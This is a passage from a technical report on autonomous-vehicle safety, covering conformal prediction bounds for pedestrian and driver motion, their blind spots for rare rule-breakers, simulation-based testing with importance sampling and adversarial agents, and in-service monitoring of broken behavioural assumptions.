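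A drive includes many predictions, and each can fail. Lindemann and colleagues therefore divide the accepted failure probability by the number of time steps, $T$. For 20 steps and a total of 5%, each region may fail only 0.25% of the time. The chance of any failure is at most the sum of these chances, which gives

$$P(\text{safety distance kept at every step}) \ge 1-\delta$$

The planner replans at every step, so the proof requires only the region one step ahead to be correct each time. The proof also assumes that the planner always finds a path and that the vehicle's driving doesn't change how people move.

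In a simulated scene with three pedestrians, 498 of 500 test recordings stayed within all their regions, well above the required 95%. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians and broke the safety distance in only one of 100 runs. But the guarantee for the CARLA test was weaker than 95%. Each run had 60 steps, but the researchers divided the failure probability by 30, so adding up the failure probabilities of all the steps guarantees only 90% for a full run. They also took the smallest of several bounds for each prediction time and let the planner relax the safety distance when it found no path.

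Even true 95% coverage would be far too low for a real car. To meet the earlier limit of four out-of-set cases per million encounters, derived from the EU's suggested target, a conformal bound needs at least 249,999 calibration encounters. With that minimum number, its radius would be the largest error among them. To be 95% confident that the bound from one particular calibration set meets the limit, the developer would need about three times as many encounters, as under the $3/n$ rule.

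### How 95% coverage can leave out every violator

Suppose 1% of pedestrians break a rule, and the predictor is so wrong about them that all of them end up outside their regions. The overall target can still be met:

| Pedestrians | Number | Inside the region | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rules | 9,900 | 9,504 | 96% |
| Break a rule | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 9,504 | 95.04% |

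This outcome is likely whenever the predictor makes its largest errors on violators, because the method ranks people by prediction error and leaves out those with the largest errors.

A higher target helps only if it is extremely high. At 99%, the bound can leave out all 100 violators, as long as it covers everyone else. Guaranteeing that it covers 90 of them requires an overall target of 99.9%. If only one person in 10,000 commits the violation, covering 90% of violators requires a target of 99.999%. Every pedestrian then gets a region large enough for a violator. If violators end up 5 metres from their predicted positions, the vehicle has to stay more than 5 metres from every pedestrian's predicted position, which would make many ordinary streets impassable.

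Coverage also counts every miss equally, whether someone walks 1.3 metres further along the pavement than predicted or ends up 1.3 metres inside the vehicle's lane.

Good overall coverage is therefore weak evidence that a predictor handles unusual road users well. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that its motorway predictor's coverage closely matched the 95% target after conformal calibration. Coverage would be the same whether the remaining 5% were harmless errors or included every driver who swerved.

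Medical research shows the problem more clearly. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), conformal bounds met their 90% target overall, but coverage was about 99% for people aged 18 to 39 and only 82% for those aged 60 or over, who had the highest risk of heart disease.

Developers can't solve this by demanding 95% coverage for every individual. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes proofs that, without further assumptions about the data, such coverage would require prediction regions of infinite average size. Developers can realistically promise coverage for particular groups instead.

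### Separate bounds for separate groups

The simplest way to protect a group is to calibrate the error bound separately on that group's cases. In the heart-disease study, this restored 90% coverage in every group, but the system then had to refer 71% of the oldest patients to a doctor, up from 59%. A vehicle would similarly have to predict a larger region for that group and drive more slowly around its members.

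Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, apply the idea to traffic. They argue that intersections, roundabouts and merging zones need different bounds, and test their method on nuPlan, a dataset of real driving. Like a best-of-K score, their method measures the error only from the closest of several predicted paths, so a planner would have to avoid the regions around all of them to benefit from the guarantee. They also choose the closest path separately for distance along the road and distance across it. If these are different paths, the person may be outside all the regions.

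The vehicle has to identify the group when it makes its prediction. It can recognise an intersection, and perhaps a child, but not a person who is about to break a rule. Some methods, including *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025), also allow groups based on the outcome. A developer could then set one bound for futures in which a pedestrian stays on the pavement and another for futures in which the pedestrian steps out. This can guarantee coverage of people who step out, but only by placing a second region in the road for every pedestrian, including the 99% who stay on the pavement.

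A violation detector offers a compromise, because the vehicle can use the detector's flags when it sets a bound. The detector in the earlier example flagged 585 of 10,000 road users, and 90 of those flagged then committed the violation. A separate 95% bound for flagged people would miss about 29 of them at most, so it would cover at least 61 of the 100 violators, compared with possibly none before. Only 6% of road users would get the larger region. The ten violators whom the detector didn't flag would still have no protection.

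Rare groups also need a lot of data. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, give the standard formula, in which the bound becomes infinite if there are too few cases. A 95% bound needs at least 19 cases from the group, and with exactly 19 it equals the largest error among them. There is then a 14% chance that the true coverage is below 90%. Being 95% confident that coverage reaches 95% takes 59 cases:

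| Group's share of road users | Recordings needed for 19 cases | Recordings needed for 59 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,900 | 5,900 |
| 0.1% | 19,000 | 59,000 |
| 0.01% | 190,000 | 590,000 |

These figures are for a single prediction time. Splitting the allowed failure probability across 20 prediction steps, as Lindemann and colleagues did, raises the minimum from 19 cases to 399, or about 4 million recordings for the rarest group. Newer methods avoid this increase by giving each recording a single score, its largest error at any step.

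Tracking errors add to the problem. In the earlier SinD 2.0 example, five cases were real and 53 were false, so a bound calibrated on all 58 would mostly measure tracking errors.

Studies in other fields also find problems with small groups. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), using separate bounds for each group changed the results most for the smallest groups, one of which had only 45 calibration cases, and widened the gap in coverage between groups. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's patients, finds that separate bounds cover too few people when a group is small, and that a shared bound covers too few when a group has more extreme errors than the rest of the population. Both problems are likely to affect rare violators.

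Groups can also overlap, as when a child crosses near a school at night. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) presents a method that guarantees exact coverage for any finite list of groups, including overlapping ones. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tested this method and found that its prediction regions were much larger than necessary.

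### Calibration on a calmer street

Even a well-calibrated bound can fail on another street. Suppose a developer calibrates on the street in the earlier table, where 1% of pedestrians break a rule, and the vehicle then drives where 10% do. If the bound still covers 96% of the others and no violators, overall coverage falls to

$$0.90\times 0.96 = 86.4\%$$

No individual is harder to predict than before, but the share of people outside their regions has almost tripled because the new street has more of the people the bound never covered.

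If the developer knows how the two streets differ, reweighting can correct for it. Each calibration case with observed features $x$ receives the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{\text{how common } x \text{ is on the new street}}{\text{how common } x \text{ was in the calibration set}}$$

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 calibration pedestrians are children, but children make up 30% of pedestrians near a school. Each child then gets a weight of 30 and each adult about 0.71. The developer calculates the bound as before, using the total weight instead of the number of people. According to *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 that this gives valid coverage when the weights are known. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) deals with cases like this one, where group proportions differ between the calibration data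 and the place of use.

The correction weights a few people heavily, so the 1,000 cases provide about as much information as 105 equally weighted ones. If the children have the largest errors, one or two of them determine the bound for everyone. The correction can't give any weight to a group that is missing from the calibration set.

Reweighting also assumes that people with the same observed features behave the same way where the car drives as where the data was recorded, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains. It can correct for there being more children near a school, but not for those children running more often than the recorded children did, unless the features capture the reason. Drunk pedestrians outside a bar raise the same problem if the software identifies them only as adults on a pavement.

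### Bounds that adapt while driving

An adaptive bound doesn't require advance knowledge of the new street. A simple version widens the bound after every miss and narrows it slightly after every success:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t + \eta\,(m_t - \delta)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the person was outside the region and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\eta$ at 1 metre and $\delta$ at 5%, a miss adds 95 centimetres and a success removes 5, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

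Adding up these changes over $n$ predictions gives the average miss rate:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t = \delta + \frac{C_{n+1}-C_1}{\eta\, n}$$

If the bound always stays between 0 and 10 metres, the miss rate over 1,000 predictions is within one percentage point of 5%. This result does not require exchangeability, and it holds on any street, even if behaviour keeps changing.

Motion planners have used adaptive bounds for several years, for example in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) and *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024). But *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) points out that these bounds are guaranteed only on average over time, which doesn't ensure safety at any particular moment. A 5% miss rate allows about 50 misses in 1,000 predictions, and all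 of them could involve violators.

A long run of predictable pedestrians also shrinks the bound, so it may be at its smallest when someone steps out unexpectedly. The software widens it only after that person has left the region, so the change helps the next pedestrian more than the one who caused it. Lowering model confidence takes time too, but it applies to the person behaving unexpectedly.

### Bounds for any shift up to a stated size

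Another approach is to widen the bound in advance, enough to cover every change up to a chosen size $r$:

$$C_{\text{robust}} = C + \Delta(r)$$

How much to add depends on the kind of change the developer wants to guard against. If up to 2% of people on the new street might behave in ways the calibration set doesn't represent, the developer can calibrate at 97% to keep 95% coverage. On the street where the share of violators rose from 1% to 10%, the change is nine percentage points, so the developer would have to calibrate at 104%. No finite bound can therefore guarantee 95% coverage against every change of that size.

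If every error might grow by up to $r$ metres, the developer adds $r$ metres to the bound. To cover one person who is 5 metres from their predicted position, a developer with a 1.2-metre bound must therefore add 3.8 metres around everyone.

To reduce this extra caution, Rahaman and colleagues measure a feature of the current surroundings, such as traffic density, and use a generative model to produce artificial prediction errors for those conditions. The software calibrates on these errors, so the added margin only has to cover the difference between the artificial errors and the real ones.

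The researchers tested the method in a simulated two-lane corridor with one vehicle and two moving obstacles. The obstacles' speeds and destinations changed slightly across ten environments, five of which they left out when training the generative model. With the added margin, the method met the 90% coverage target in all ten, and the vehicle almost never collided. With fixed calibration and no replanning, the vehicle often broke the safety requirement. Replanning prevented many collisions even where coverage was poor, so a low collision rate doesn't show that the bounds are right.

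These were gradual changes in ordinary movement, and no obstacle suddenly changed its behaviour entirely. Each planning step also took up to half a second, a long delay for a car in city traffic.

The main difficulty is choosing $r$, the limit on the size of the change that both Long and colleagues and Rahaman and colleagues need for their guarantees. Rahaman and colleagues estimate it from a few recordings made in the new conditions, or in similar conditions if there are none. A few recordings will rarely include someone who runs into the road, so the estimate can miss the change that matters most.

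### People who react to the vehicle

The vehicle can cause the change itself. When it starts using an error bound, it leaves more room or brakes earlier, and people respond. The calibration recordings then show how people moved around the vehicle before its driving changed.

Binny and Dixit simulated three vehicles that reacted to each other. With bounds calibrated only once, 40.4% of positions fell outside the regions those bounds defined, compared with a target of at most 10%. In a test with two vehicles, only 0.3% of positions fell outside, although the target allowed 15%, and the vehicle was so cautious that the two sometimes blocked each other.

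They therefore repeat the calibration after each change in driving until the bound settles. With three vehicles, four rounds of 250 recorded drives reduced the misses to 11.0%, still slightly above the target. Retraining the predictor in every round reduced them to 7.1%. Without retraining, the bounds began to change again when the process continued beyond four rounds, so the 11.0% result may be less stable than it appears.

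Recalibration is always one step behind, because it measures how people reacted to the previous way of driving. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car. With plain recalibration, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds. They add a margin for the reaction that the next change might cause:

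$$r_{\text{new}} = q + \beta\,\lVert \pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}\rVert$$

Here $q$ is the bound measured under the old driving plan $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and $\beta$ limits how strongly people's movements can respond to a change of plan. The new plan depends on the new bound and the bound depends on the plan, so the software has to solve for both. If the measured bound is no larger than the old one, the solution is

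$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{q+\kappa\, r_{\text{old}}}{1+\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ combines people's sensitivity to the plan with the plan's sensitivity to the bound. If the old bound is 2 metres, the new measurement is 1 metre and $\kappa$ is 0.6, the next bound is 1.375 metres. The vehicle gives up its caution gradually, and in the pedestrian simulation it stayed at the 90% target throughout. Each round used 1,000 simulated runs, which would be slow to collect on real streets.

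The safety proof assumes that the first bound is already safe and that a small change in driving causes only a small change in how people move. The proof that the bounds eventually settle also requires $\kappa$ to be below one third. A second test with drones used 0.6, and the bounds still settled.

Smooth reactions are a reasonable assumption for someone who walks a little further from an approaching car, but they poorly describe a pedestrian in Wongpiromsarn's example who crosses only if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s². No finite $\beta$ covers this pedestrian's jump from standing on the pavement to being in the road, because an arbitrarily small increase in braking can trigger it.

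## Testing against simulated road users, and checking assumptions in service

Conformal bounds describe how far people tend to stray from a forecast, but not how a vehicle responds when someone strays further. Developers mostly test this in simulation, because staging thousands of violations is slow on a test track and dangerous on a street. But the simulated pedestrians and drivers are also behavioural models. If they rarely break rules, the vehicle can pass with little testing on the behaviour that its own forecasts leave out.

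### Polite traffic and a crash rate of zero

Whether a vehicle crashes in simulation can depend on how the surrounding traffic is simulated. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) tested one simple automated driving model in two kinds of simulated motorway traffic. In each, the car made 5 million drives of 400 metres, or about 1.2 million miles in total. The first kind came from SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, with a standard car-following model tuned to recordings from Michigan. For the second, the researchers drew each driver's acceleration and lane changes from the full spread of behaviour in about 8,200 hours of recordings.

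| Simulated traffic | Crashes in 5 million runs | Crash rate per run |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted to the spread of real behaviour | 276 | About 1 in 18,000 |

SUMO's traffic is designed to be free of accidents. Zero crashes in 5 million runs puts the crash rate below about 1 in 1.7 million with 95% confidence, by the $3/n$ bound. This limit is correct for SUMO's traffic, but in the other traffic the same car crashed at about 90 times that rate.

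The higher rate, one crash every 4,500 miles, is also inaccurate, because human drivers crash far less often. The researchers fitted their traffic to normal speeds and gaps, not to crash records. They also capped braking at 4 m/s², so no simulated driver made a full emergency stop. Where the recordings contained no data, the simulation used standard driver models, so it was least realistic in the situations that people rarely get into.

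Simulated traffic that is too well behaved can also lead developers to make a vehicle less safe. Suppose a developer compares a planner that stays two seconds behind the car ahead with one that stays one second behind. If no simulated driver brakes hard, neither version crashes, and the one-second version looks better because it holds up traffic less. A developer who chooses it removes a safety margin, and nothing in the test results shows that the margin mattered.

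### Simulating rare acts more often

Realistic violations make a simulation slow, because most runs contain none. The plain method, which *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) sets out, draws $n$ cases from realistic traffic $p$ and calculates the share that end in a crash:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i),\qquad x_i\sim p$$

Here $I(x_i)$ is 1 if case $x_i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Importance sampling instead draws cases from altered traffic $q$, in which dangerous acts are more common, and gives each crash a weight to compensate:

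$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},\qquad x_i\sim q$$

Suppose a driver runs a red light late in 1 of 100,000 encounters, and the tested vehicle crashes in 5% of those. The true crash rate is then 5 in 10 million. Plain simulation would need 500 million runs to produce 250 crashes. If the developer makes the driver run the light in half of all runs, 10,000 runs are enough. Each crash gets a weight of

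$$\frac{0.00001}{0.5} = 0.00002$$

and the estimate is $250 \times 0.00002 / 10{,}000$, which is again 5 in 10 million.

The weight depends on the probability the traffic model assigns to the act, so any error in that probability also affects the result. If the model gives late red-light running a probability of 1 in a million when the true figure is 1 in 100,000, the estimated crash rate is ten times too low. Running more simulations reduces the random error in the estimate but does not correct this bias. If several acts can cause crashes, each act's contribution is wrong by the same factor as its probability.

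If the act has a probability of zero, it has no effect on the result. Even if a developer forces it to happen in half of all runs and the vehicle crashes every time, each crash gets a weight of zero.

In practice, a test may never produce such an act. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, choose which acts to make more common by giving each possible act $u$ of a nearby vehicle a criticality score:

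$$V(u) = P(u)\times P(\text{crash}\mid u)$$

The first factor comes from the traffic model. If that factor is zero for an act, the score is zero however dangerous the act would be, so there is no reason to include the act in the test.

The second factor comes from a model of human driving, used in place of the tested vehicle. An act therefore gets a low score if a human would handle it easily, even if the vehicle's software would not. Liu and colleagues include some natural behaviour in the tests to catch such cases, but these cases come up rarely and have large weights, so a few of them can change the estimate considerably.

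### Traffic fitted to real crashes

A developer can reduce these errors by fitting the simulated traffic to crash records as well as to ordinary driving. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) did this with their system NeuralNDE for a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They had recordings of normal traffic there, along with crash videos and police reports.

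NeuralNDE begins with a network that imitates recorded drivers. Unlike SUMO's drivers, those controlled by such a network crash far too often, because the recordings contain very few dangerous moments and the network's small errors build up. A second network, trained on physics and driving rules, corrects movements that would lead to a conflict. With a certain probability, the software skips the correction and lets the conflict happen.

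The researchers set that probability to match the real crash rate and mix of crash types. In about 15,000 simulated hours, vehicles had 12.5 crashes per 100,000 km, compared with 12.1 in reality. This match is mostly a result of the fitting, so it is weak evidence that the simulated drivers behave realistically. The other comparisons are better evidence. The researchers report that the simulation accurately reproduced speeds, distances, yielding, crash severity and near misses, which they measured by the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it.

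These results support using NeuralNDE to estimate how often a vehicle would crash with other vehicles at that roundabout. They give much weaker support for using it elsewhere, because the crash data came from a single site and the researchers checked their model of a roundabout in Germany only in normal driving.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained background vehicles to challenge the vehicle being tested. Most moments of driving have no bearing on any crash, so a network that learns from all of them gets almost no useful signal. Dense learning removes the irrelevant moments and trains the network only on the critical ones. Test vehicles then meet more rare events in less time (Michigan Engineering, 2023), which makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. An earlier version of the method, described in *Intelligent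 driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, matched the accuracy of plain simulation on motorways.

Feng and colleagues describe their method as unbiased, which is correct in the narrow sense that, with enough runs, the weighted result approaches the crash rate in the underlying traffic model. How closely that rate matches the one on real roads depends on how accurately the model represents traffic.

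Liu and colleagues extend this line of work by simulating human error. At each moment, every simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. These lapses cause dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and failures to yield. The researchers then adjust the error probabilities, by at most a factor of two per round, until the mix of crashes resembles local records.

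The method is based on crash studies that attribute about 41% of crashes to recognition failures and 33% to bad decisions. But it appears to model both as a failure to notice another road user, and the two errors may lead to different behaviour. For example, a driver who sees the cross traffic and tries to beat the light anyway may speed up, whereas one who never noticed the traffic may not.

Matching the crash rate also leaves an important question open, because frequent mild errors can cause as many crashes as rare severe ones. Suppose two traffic models both give human drivers one crash per million encounters, and the tested vehicle crashes after 1% of errors in either:

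| | Rare severe errors | Frequent mild errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per million encounters | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of errors after which a human driver crashes | 1% | 0.1% |
| Human crashes per million encounters | 1 | 1 |
| Automated vehicle's crashes per million encounters | 1 | 10 |

Both models match the crash records perfectly, but their estimates for the automated vehicle differ by a factor of ten. Data on near misses help choose between them, because the second model would produce many more near misses.

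Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, cite research suggesting that police reports miss 30% to 40% of minor crashes. They also warn that a simulator can reproduce overall statistics and still leave out combinations of factors that cause fatal crashes, such as a slippery road, poor visibility and late braking. Simulators usually vary such factors independently. If each of the three occurs in 1% of simulated cases, all three occur together in only one case in a million, whereas on a real foggy winter night they tend to occur together.

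### Agents that search for failures

Adversarial testing looks for any situation in which the vehicle fails, whether or not the traffic is typical. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents EVITA, a tool that does this by evolving traffic scenarios. It starts with a set of scenarios, keeps those in which the fewest vehicles produce the most numerous and varied interactions, then combines and alters them to make new ones. EVITA counts an interaction when a vehicle changes its planned path and the likely cause is another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign.

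Every vehicle in these scenarios runs automated driving software. The researchers used Apollo for city streets and FrenetiX, an open-source motion planner, for motorways and suburban roads. In one example, a car avoids a vehicle that follows a fixed script, but the two collide when the same software drives both and each reacts to the other. EVITA produced a greater variety of interactions than DoppelTest, the only comparable open-source tool the researchers knew of.

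EVITA's basic realism checks ensure that vehicles start on the road and have a driving task they can complete, but they don't compare the vehicles' behaviour with that of human drivers. Because the tests involve no human drivers, the results also provide little evidence of how the software copes with someone who runs a red light.

An adversarial search can prove that a failure exists, which is often enough reason to fix the software, but not how often the failure would happen. If a search finds 50 crashes with sprinting pedestrians and two with cars pulling out slowly, the counts depend on which scenarios it tried, and the slow cars could still cause more crashes on the road. To estimate the risk from a failure, a developer has to estimate how often people behave that way, for example from recorded traffic. Finding no failures doesn't establish safety, since the search may have stopped too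 early.

The search also needs limits on what the simulated road users can do. A car travelling at 50 km/h will hit a pedestrian who steps out 5 metres in front of it, whatever the software does. Simulating that crash is useful only if the developer asks whether the car should have been going more slowly beforehand. Limiting the search to recorded movements avoids such cases but brings back the bias towards normal behaviour.

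### A simulated pedestrian with human limits

A third kind of test agent is designed to reproduce how people decide. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated pedestrian to cross the road while perceiving only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, within 70 metres, and slightly misjudging their distance. The pedestrian chooses every 0.3 seconds whether to stop, walk, run or step back, and takes about a third of a second to act on a change.

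The researchers gave the pedestrian points for reaching the other side and took points away for delay, running, coming too close to a vehicle and being hit, but didn't program particular crossing habits. Through trial and error in CARLA, a driving simulator, the pedestrian learned to hesitate, accept shorter gaps after a long wait, turn back halfway and cross lane by lane in heavy traffic.

Wang and colleagues checked ten such behaviours against earlier studies of people, mostly for the direction of an effect, such as whether hesitation became more common in denser traffic. For decisions about gaps and yielding cars, they compared the model directly with experimental data from people and found the same pattern, but at different times and distances. They report that an existing adversarial model, nicknamed the "suicidal pedestrian", reproduces none of the ten.

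The collision rate is unrealistically high. Vehicles hit the new pedestrian in 7.5% of 10,000 attempts to cross, compared with 23.3% for the pedestrian supplied with CARLA. At the lower rate, a person who crossed one road twice a day would be hit about once a week. The traffic was unusually dangerous because the researchers switched off yielding to pedestrians, and the pedestrian couldn't see the traffic lights. The points system probably contributes too. The pedestrian loses 120 points for being hit and 0.2 points for each second of waiting, so the penalty for a collision is the same as for ten minutes of waiting.

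Testers can use the model to see how a vehicle handles hesitation, retreat and sudden changes of pace, which scripted pedestrians rarely show. It can't provide a crash rate, and it leaves out much of the behaviour most relevant to this report. Wang and colleagues note that it doesn't cover jaywalking or obedience to signals, among other things. The simulated pedestrian runs at 3 m/s, slower than the child in the earlier braking example, and always pays attention to the nearest vehicles, so it can't represent someone looking at a phone.

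### The 2026 behavioural safety assessment

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports the results of a test that outsiders can run without access to a vehicle's software. The researchers mainly tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS. The first part of the assessment resembles a driving test, with 14 set situations. The researchers ran each case three times, and a collision in any run meant failing that situation.

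Autoware.Universe passed six of the 14. It had no collisions when following a car, responding to a vehicle that cut in or drifted over from the next lane, passing a stopped vehicle, obeying a traffic light or meeting a pedestrian at a crosswalk. It failed the other eight:

| Situation | Cases | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% |
| Oncoming vehicle strays into the lane | 51 | 71.2% |
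| Another vehicle turns left across the car's path | 99 | 55.6% |
| Another vehicle merges into a roundabout | 74 | 45.9% |
| The car turns right | 37 | 32.4% |
| The car merges into a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| Another vehicle turns right | 72 | 2.8% |
| The car turns left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% |

The software had no collisions with pedestrians at a crosswalk in 150 runs, but it did collide with pedestrians elsewhere, which resembles the failure in Tempe. The researchers gave the software the true position of every road user, so the fault must lie in how it predicted the pedestrian's movement, planned its response or carried it out, rather than in detection.

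The researchers deliberately chose more cases from the difficult end of the range, so the 78.8% doesn't mean that the software would hit four in five jaywalkers. They included only cases they considered avoidable, based on how hard human drivers brake in recordings. The test therefore leaves out situations that would require harder braking than any recorded.

A pass comes with a stated confidence of 95%. Unlike the usual statistical confidence, this relies on the assumption that a vehicle that passes one case will also pass similar ones. A learned system can break that assumption by failing in a narrow range of conditions between two cases it passed.

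The second part of the assessment estimated Autoware.Universe's crash rate from about 3,500 laps of a simulated test site, in traffic where importance sampling made dangerous acts more common. The estimate was about 3,010 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in Michigan have 3.00 crashes per million miles, and the simulated human traffic had a similar rate of 2.93. Even if police records missed 40% of all human crashes, the software's rate would still be about 600 times the human rate.

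Two faults the researchers found involve opposite assumptions about whether other drivers will follow the rules. When the car had priority, it didn't slow for an aggressive driver who was clearly not going to yield, and responded only once that driver was in its path. In another case, it stopped at a green light for a car on the cross street, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights and predicted that the other car would drive through on red. Adjusting the software to predict more rule-following, or less, in every situation would therefore fix one fault and worsen the other.

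The researchers also tested a Tesla Model 3, running version 12.5.5 of the Full Self-Driving software, in ten cases on a real track. In five, a dummy vehicle turned left across its path, and in the other five, a dummy child crossed the road outside a crosswalk. The Tesla passed all ten, but at only 20 mph. Even if the cases had been a random sample, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The track tests show that outsiders can examine a commercial car this way, but there were too few to compare it with Autoware.Universe.

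Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that tests should cover basic driving as well as extreme cases. The Autoware.Universe results support this conclusion, since the system also crashed while turning right.

### Counting broken assumptions in service

A fleet in service can measure the out-of-set rate of real road users, which a simulation has to assume. Each vehicle's software stores the behaviour set it used at each moment. A few seconds later, it compares that set with what each person did and logs anyone who left it, whether or not anything dangerous followed. On their drives near Munich, Koschi and Althoff similarly counted how often measured movement exceeded the assumed limits.

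Counting only near misses would be simpler, and researchers have long done so with human drivers. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study recorded 760 near-crashes and 68 crashes during everyday driving in instrumented cars, according to *An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022). The study defined a near-crash as a conflict that required a quick, severe manoeuvre to avoid a collision.

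That definition can miss the events that matter for a behaviour set. A vehicle that slows gently for a jaywalker records no near-crash, even though the jaywalker's behaviour may have been outside the set. A vehicle that never notices the jaywalker doesn't brake or swerve, so if she gets across in time, its braking record won't show the failure. It is also hard to estimate crashes from near misses. Li and colleagues point out that many conflicts in which a collision was less than 1.5 seconds away end safely.

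Departures from the set give much earlier warning than crashes. Take the earlier limit of four out-of-set cases per million encounters, and a fleet with 100,000 encounters a day. In 30 days, the fleet should record about 12 departures and, if 5% of them end in a collision, 0.6 crashes. Now suppose the true rate is twice the limit:

| In 30 days | Expected at the limit | Expected at twice the limit |
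|---|---|---|
| Departures from the behaviour set | 12 | 24 |
| Crashes | 0.6 | 1.2 |

If the fleet were within the limit, the chance of counting 24 or more departures would be about 1 in 700, so such a count would be strong evidence of a problem. One crash would be weak evidence, because the chance of at least one is 45% at the limit and 70% at twice the limit.

Someone has to check the count, since tracking errors can look like departures. The large US driving study SHRP 2 covered 34.5 million miles and found about 7,000 near-crashes. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) describes how a program first flagged possible events and trained reviewers then confirmed them on video. The same approach could work for a fleet. With one real departure per 10,000 encounters and one false alarm per 1,000, the example fleet would produce about 110 flagged recordings a day, which a small team could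 review. The team would also need to check a random sample of the other recordings to find road users the sensors missed.

If recordings confirm that people outside schools often run faster than the assumed limit, the developer can raise the limit there and accept lower vehicle speeds, or keep the vehicles away when school ends. If a departure from the assumptions is rare and the vehicle handles it well, the developer can leave the assumptions unchanged and include the measured rate in the safety case. The recordings also provide realistic cases for simulation, and counts of departures can be used to correct the probabilities in importance sampling.

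Measurements of this kind are called safety performance indicators in UL 4600, a US standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. Each indicator links a claim in the safety case to something measurable and a limit. For example, the claim that pedestrians near the route don't exceed 2 m/s could have a limit of one exception per 10,000 encounters. If the fleet records more, the claim is no longer supported, even if nobody has been hurt, and the developer has to revise the claim or change the vehicle. Under the standard, developers largely choose their own indicators and limits.

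A low count of departures from the set of assumed behaviours is meaningful only alongside the set itself. A company can lower the count by widening the set, but this makes the vehicle drive more cautiously only if the planner also uses the wider set. End-to-end networks may have no explicit set, so their developers would have to write one separately and count departures from it.

Outsiders have little access to records of broken assumptions. The EU and UN rules require manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service and report to authorities, but don't give the public access to the logs. In the United States, NHTSA publishes companies' crash reports, although companies can ask it to keep details confidential. If a pedestrian does something outside the vehicle's assumed behaviour set and walks away unhurt, the event normally appears only in the company's own records. Liu and colleagues note that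 companies such as Waymo, Cruise and Aurora have publicly described their safety processes, but the details of their tests remain largely inaccessible. Outside testers can measure whether a vehicle crashes, but they would need to know what it assumed to count how often those assumptions were broken.
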